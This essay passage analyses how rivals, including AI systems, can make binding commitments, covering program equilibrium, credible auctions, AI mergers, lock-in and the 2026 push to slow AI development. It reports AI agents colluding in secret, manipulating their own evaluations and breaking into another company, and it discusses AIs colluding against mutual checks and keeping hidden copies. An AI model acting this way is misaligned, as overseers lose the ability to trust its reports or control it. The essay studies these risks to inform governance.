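Real fishers have solved a similar problem by making their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had fought over the best fishing spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a rota. Each September they draw lots for starting spots, and every day each boat moves one spot along the coast. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher whose turn it is, so the fishers don't need to pay a guard.

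The rota works because cheating is easy to see and the fishers know one another. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that AI agents may lack these advantages. Ostrom's communities relied on rules about membership, monitoring and penalties, but an agent's owner can copy it, replace it or give it a new identity. Törnberg therefore proposes holding a person or organisation responsible for each agent and keeping records of what it did.

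Nintil also points out that the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk without a world government. They fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Some of the cuts followed treaties that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile bases, and either side could have resumed building if the other had cheated. This is good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves when they can check on each other, although missiles are easier to count than computer programs. In the later essay *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argues that the gloomiest conclusions depend on treating real life as perfect competition.

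Trying to create a singleton could start a war. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that a country has a reason to strike first if it believes a rival will soon control the world, even if the rival's machine could never have worked. The institute would rather have many AI systems check one another, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. Decisions would be slower, but no one system could take over. *The Polarity Problem* also argues that a world with several powers would probably be safer, but notes that only one power may emerge if the first power-seeking AI grows strong well before the second appears.

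The systems might also cooperate instead of checking one another. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, to learn how the evaluation worked. For AI systems that review research, Törnberg recommends using models from different developers and recording each verdict before the reviewers see one another's. A planner's proposals could be reviewed in the same way.

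### Programs that read each other's code

Bill and Rose keep their caps because each gains by doing so whatever the other does. Suppose each instead submits a computer program to make the decision, and each program can read the other's code first. Bill's program gives his cap away if Rose's program is identical to it, and otherwise keeps the cap. If Rose submits the same program, they swap and each ends with 2. If she submits any other, Bill keeps his cap and she ends with 1 at most. So when both submit this program, neither can gain by being the only one to change.

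Two people can each write a program that cooperates only if the other's code matches its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee. The programs let the two people make a conditional promise that each can check, which they couldn't do by talking. But the cooperation breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it fails if one side adds a comment to its code, because the programs no longer match, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

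*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will give its cap away. If it finds a proof, it gives away its own cap, and otherwise it keeps the cap. Nobody can exploit it, because it never gives its cap to a program that keeps its own.

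Two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about what the other will do. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both programs give their caps away. If S had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and give their caps away, which would make S true. The programs' proof system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove that they will swap.

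Programs may not need to see all of each other's code to cooperate. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that when programs could learn more about each other, they could sustain more cooperation, and more of it emerged as successful programs spread. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that people rely on to check one another could use what they know about each other to collude.

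All of this assumes that the code shown is the code that runs. Bill could show Rose one program and run another, or he could run the right program and then refuse to let go of his cap. To rule this out, someone would have to run both programs on a machine that neither of them can tamper with, and hold the caps until the programs finish. Today's AI systems are also harder to check, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and researchers can't yet tell from those numbers what a system will do in every situation.

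### An organiser who might cheat

Whoever holds the caps might also cheat. The impossibility theorems assume that the planner follows its own rules, but the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li dropped this assumption in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020). They call a mechanism credible if the organiser can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that no participant would notice.

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. Bidders have no reason to lie, because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price. But only the seller sees all the bids, so the seller can claim that somebody else bid $99 and charge the winner that amount. The winner can't check this, and the other bidder still loses and notices nothing.

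In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the seller can't inflate it. However, people then have to guess how far below the item's worth to them they should bid. An auction with a rising price avoids this guesswork, and the seller doesn't gain by inflating the price if the minimum is set correctly. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the minimum is $50. If the second-last bidder drops out at $60, the seller could pretend that someone is still bidding and push the price to $70. But there is a one-in-four chance that the last bidder would drop out before then and leave the item unsold, so the seller would expect $52.50 on average instead of a certain $60.

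| Auction | One sealed round | Honesty is best for bidders | Seller can't gain by secret cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rising price | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li proved that no auction that earns the seller as much as possible can have all three properties.

A planner that collects private reports is in much the same position as the seller in the second-price auction. Software that gathered homeowners' minimum prices could report higher ones to the developer and keep the difference. A kidney registry could move a favoured patient ahead and claim that a test had ruled out the others. A more capable planner would be better at inventing explanations that nobody could disprove, so participants need rules they can check themselves.

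In 2020 Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg used cryptography to design an auction in which bidders pay a deposit and publish their bids in a locked form that they can't change, then unlock them once everyone has done so. The seller can still add fake bidders, but has to choose their bids before seeing the real ones. Under certain conditions, this gives a sealed-bid auction the other two properties. The design can't make a dishonest seller deliver the goods, though, so a buyer still needs a court.

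### Mergers and a jointly built enforcer

AI systems might be able to cooperate with each other without courts. The computer engineer Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies. Dai explains that companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have to stop their managers from serving themselves. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue the aims of both. They could transfer their resources to it in small instalments, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

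In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that such laws would also protect people living among far more capable machines, as a foreign country's laws protect retirees who live there. Dai also argues that an AI that people can shut down or alter probably couldn't merge with one that they can't, so developers who keep control of their systems might lose out to those who don't.

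To merge into a third AI, the two AIs would still have to agree on how much weight it should give each one's aims, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength unless the other could inspect it. One of them could also leave a copy of itself on a hidden computer. In the experiment by Wyse and colleagues, agents did better with contracts, but the game enforced those contracts for them. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can create such an enforcer themselves.

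Alexander later helped Daniel Kokotajlo and others write *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast in which two governments try something similar. American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty and jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, mainly to enforce it, even if someone later gives Consensus-1 other orders or tries to retrain it. Consensus-1 runs on chips that reveal any tampering, and both countries gradually replace their other chips with these.

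The treaty doesn't protect the people it is meant for. In one of the story's two endings, both AIs that design Consensus-1 are secretly disloyal, and Consensus-1 serves them and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese one bargains away its own government's interests. The governments can inspect the chips, but they don't understand the AI negotiators or Consensus-1 well enough to know what they have agreed to. A story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it does illustrate the hardest thing to verify, which is whose interests the AIs serve.

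| Way to bind a promise | What people must be able to check | Who has the power to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | That the code on display is the code that runs | Whoever controls the computer and the goods |
| Credible auction | Their own dealings with the seller | A court |
| Merged AI | That neither side has kept a copy or resources | The merged AI |
| Consensus-1 | Its purpose, its chips and the absence of other chips | Consensus-1 |
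| Arms treaty with inspections | Weapons and bases | Each side, by rearming |

Consensus-1 would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton once it controlled the armies and industry of both countries and no one else could challenge it. The arms treaty is the only device in the table that has restrained rival powers in practice, and it gives no one power over both. It works only if each side can respond in time, which may not be possible if one side can gain a decisive lead in a few weeks.

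### Arrangements that nobody could undo

A device that makes promises unbreakable can enforce bad promises as well as good ones. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the system, but nobody can safely stop. Nintil replies that it would soon collapse. Somebody would criticise it over dinner, their family wouldn't kill them, and the criticism would spread from one group of friends to the next. This is a good objection as long as families can talk in private and the state depends on relatives to do the killing. If machines listened to every conversation and carried out the punishments, the state could survive even with every citizen wanting it gone.

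Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by AI, with no serious outside rival, could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Dictatorships have often ended because the leader died, the heirs quarrelled, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. An AI-run institution could avoid the internal causes. It could store an exact record of its aims in many places, correct any copying errors, and test each new AI against the record before giving it any power. If the record was unclear, the institution might consult a detailed computer simulation of the people who wrote it.

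Their conclusion concerns what would be technically possible, not what is likely. It assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems precise and lasting aims, which they can't yet do reliably, and that one institution or alliance is strong enough to defeat everyone else. But Alexander's gardener and a trustworthy Consensus-1 would need the same conditions, so anyone who hopes for either has to take lock-in seriously.

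Good intentions wouldn't remove the danger. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should avoid fixing their values permanently, because earlier generations were badly wrong about some of theirs. Most large societies once accepted slavery, and a planner built then to enforce their values permanently would still be enforcing slavery now. Yudkowsky thinks someone may have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He illustrates the power this would require with the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, though he doesn't recommend doing so. Carlsmith worries about what else a group with that much power could do.

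An enforcer could have an expiry date, but that weakens the promises it protects. If two rivals keep a truce only because cheating this year would bring punishment next year, they have no reason to keep it in the final year. Both can foresee this, so the threat of punishment also fails the year before, and so on back to the start. Letting both sides renew the treaty well before it ends would reduce the problem, as long as neither expects to be strong enough by then to do without it.

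Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, recommends limiting the danger before anyone has such power. It proposes spreading data centres and the makers of essential chip components across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many groups. These measures would also work against the economic centralisation that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, and make it harder for plotters to use coordination tools unopposed. Forethought argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI takes over most research, because a country or company that already knows it has won has little reason to share.

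Leaders might also have much less time for each decision if AI compressed a century of technical progress into a decade. Forethought cites Robert Kennedy's remark that if the decision in the Cuban missile crisis had been made within 24 hours, it would have been quite different and far riskier. Forethought expects AI advisers to help, but people and institutions would still be slow. Its advice also contains a tension, because spreading AI among more groups makes it harder for any of them to seize control but increases the number who would have to agree to slow down.

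### The race among AI developers

AI companies are already facing this problem. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

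Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could stop a dangerous training run. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't want a general pause.

Whether such a plan can work depends partly on how each company values the possible outcomes. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 3, a race at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. If it values racing alone at 4, because it would win the market, it will race whatever the others do, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If it values racing alone at only 2, because it would still fear losing control of what it built, it will slow down once it is sure that the others will, and the race is a coordination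 trap. The leaders' statements fit the second case, but a leader who expected no deal could say the same things without having to act on them.

Even in a coordination trap, each company would need to see what the others were doing. Swedish drivers could see which side of the road everyone was using, but one laboratory can't look inside another's computers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed part of a design for this. AI chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors could check whether a company's account of its training would produce the same snapshots. The snapshots would help much less in enforcing Amodei's waiting period, because a model runs on the same chips in much the same way whether it is helping with research or answering customers. The employees' request for better tools therefore seems justified, and the missing-design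 view explains part of the problem.

American law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown was in effect an illegal agreement between rivals. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

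The subscribers' concern is reasonable, because competition law usually forbids companies from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and customers can't easily tell whether such an agreement is a precaution or a way to avoid competing. Congress could remove the legal risk, as it did for the doctors' match in 2004. But the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the competition experts consulted opposed a formal exemption, though they favoured guidance from regulators.

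A law that set the pace would avoid this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with one another. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly AI capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

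Critics suspect that the companies want regulation to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". That could be true of compulsory assessments and tests, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. The criticism is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up.

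An American law on training wouldn't bind Chinese rivals. If American companies were more than 90 days ahead, they could observe the waiting period and keep their lead. With a smaller lead, they could fall behind, and the government would have to either agree a treaty with China or accept that risk. A treaty would need inspections that both countries trusted, and those would depend on the same unfinished tools.

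The most immediate obstacle to an agreement among the American companies is legal, because a private agreement would expose them to lawsuits and there is no law they can rely on instead. The most immediate obstacle to an agreement with China is the difficulty of checking compliance. It is harder to judge from company leaders' statements how much of an obstacle the companies' own interests are. Their lobbying on a bill that set a binding limit would be better evidence, because they could lose something by supporting it.
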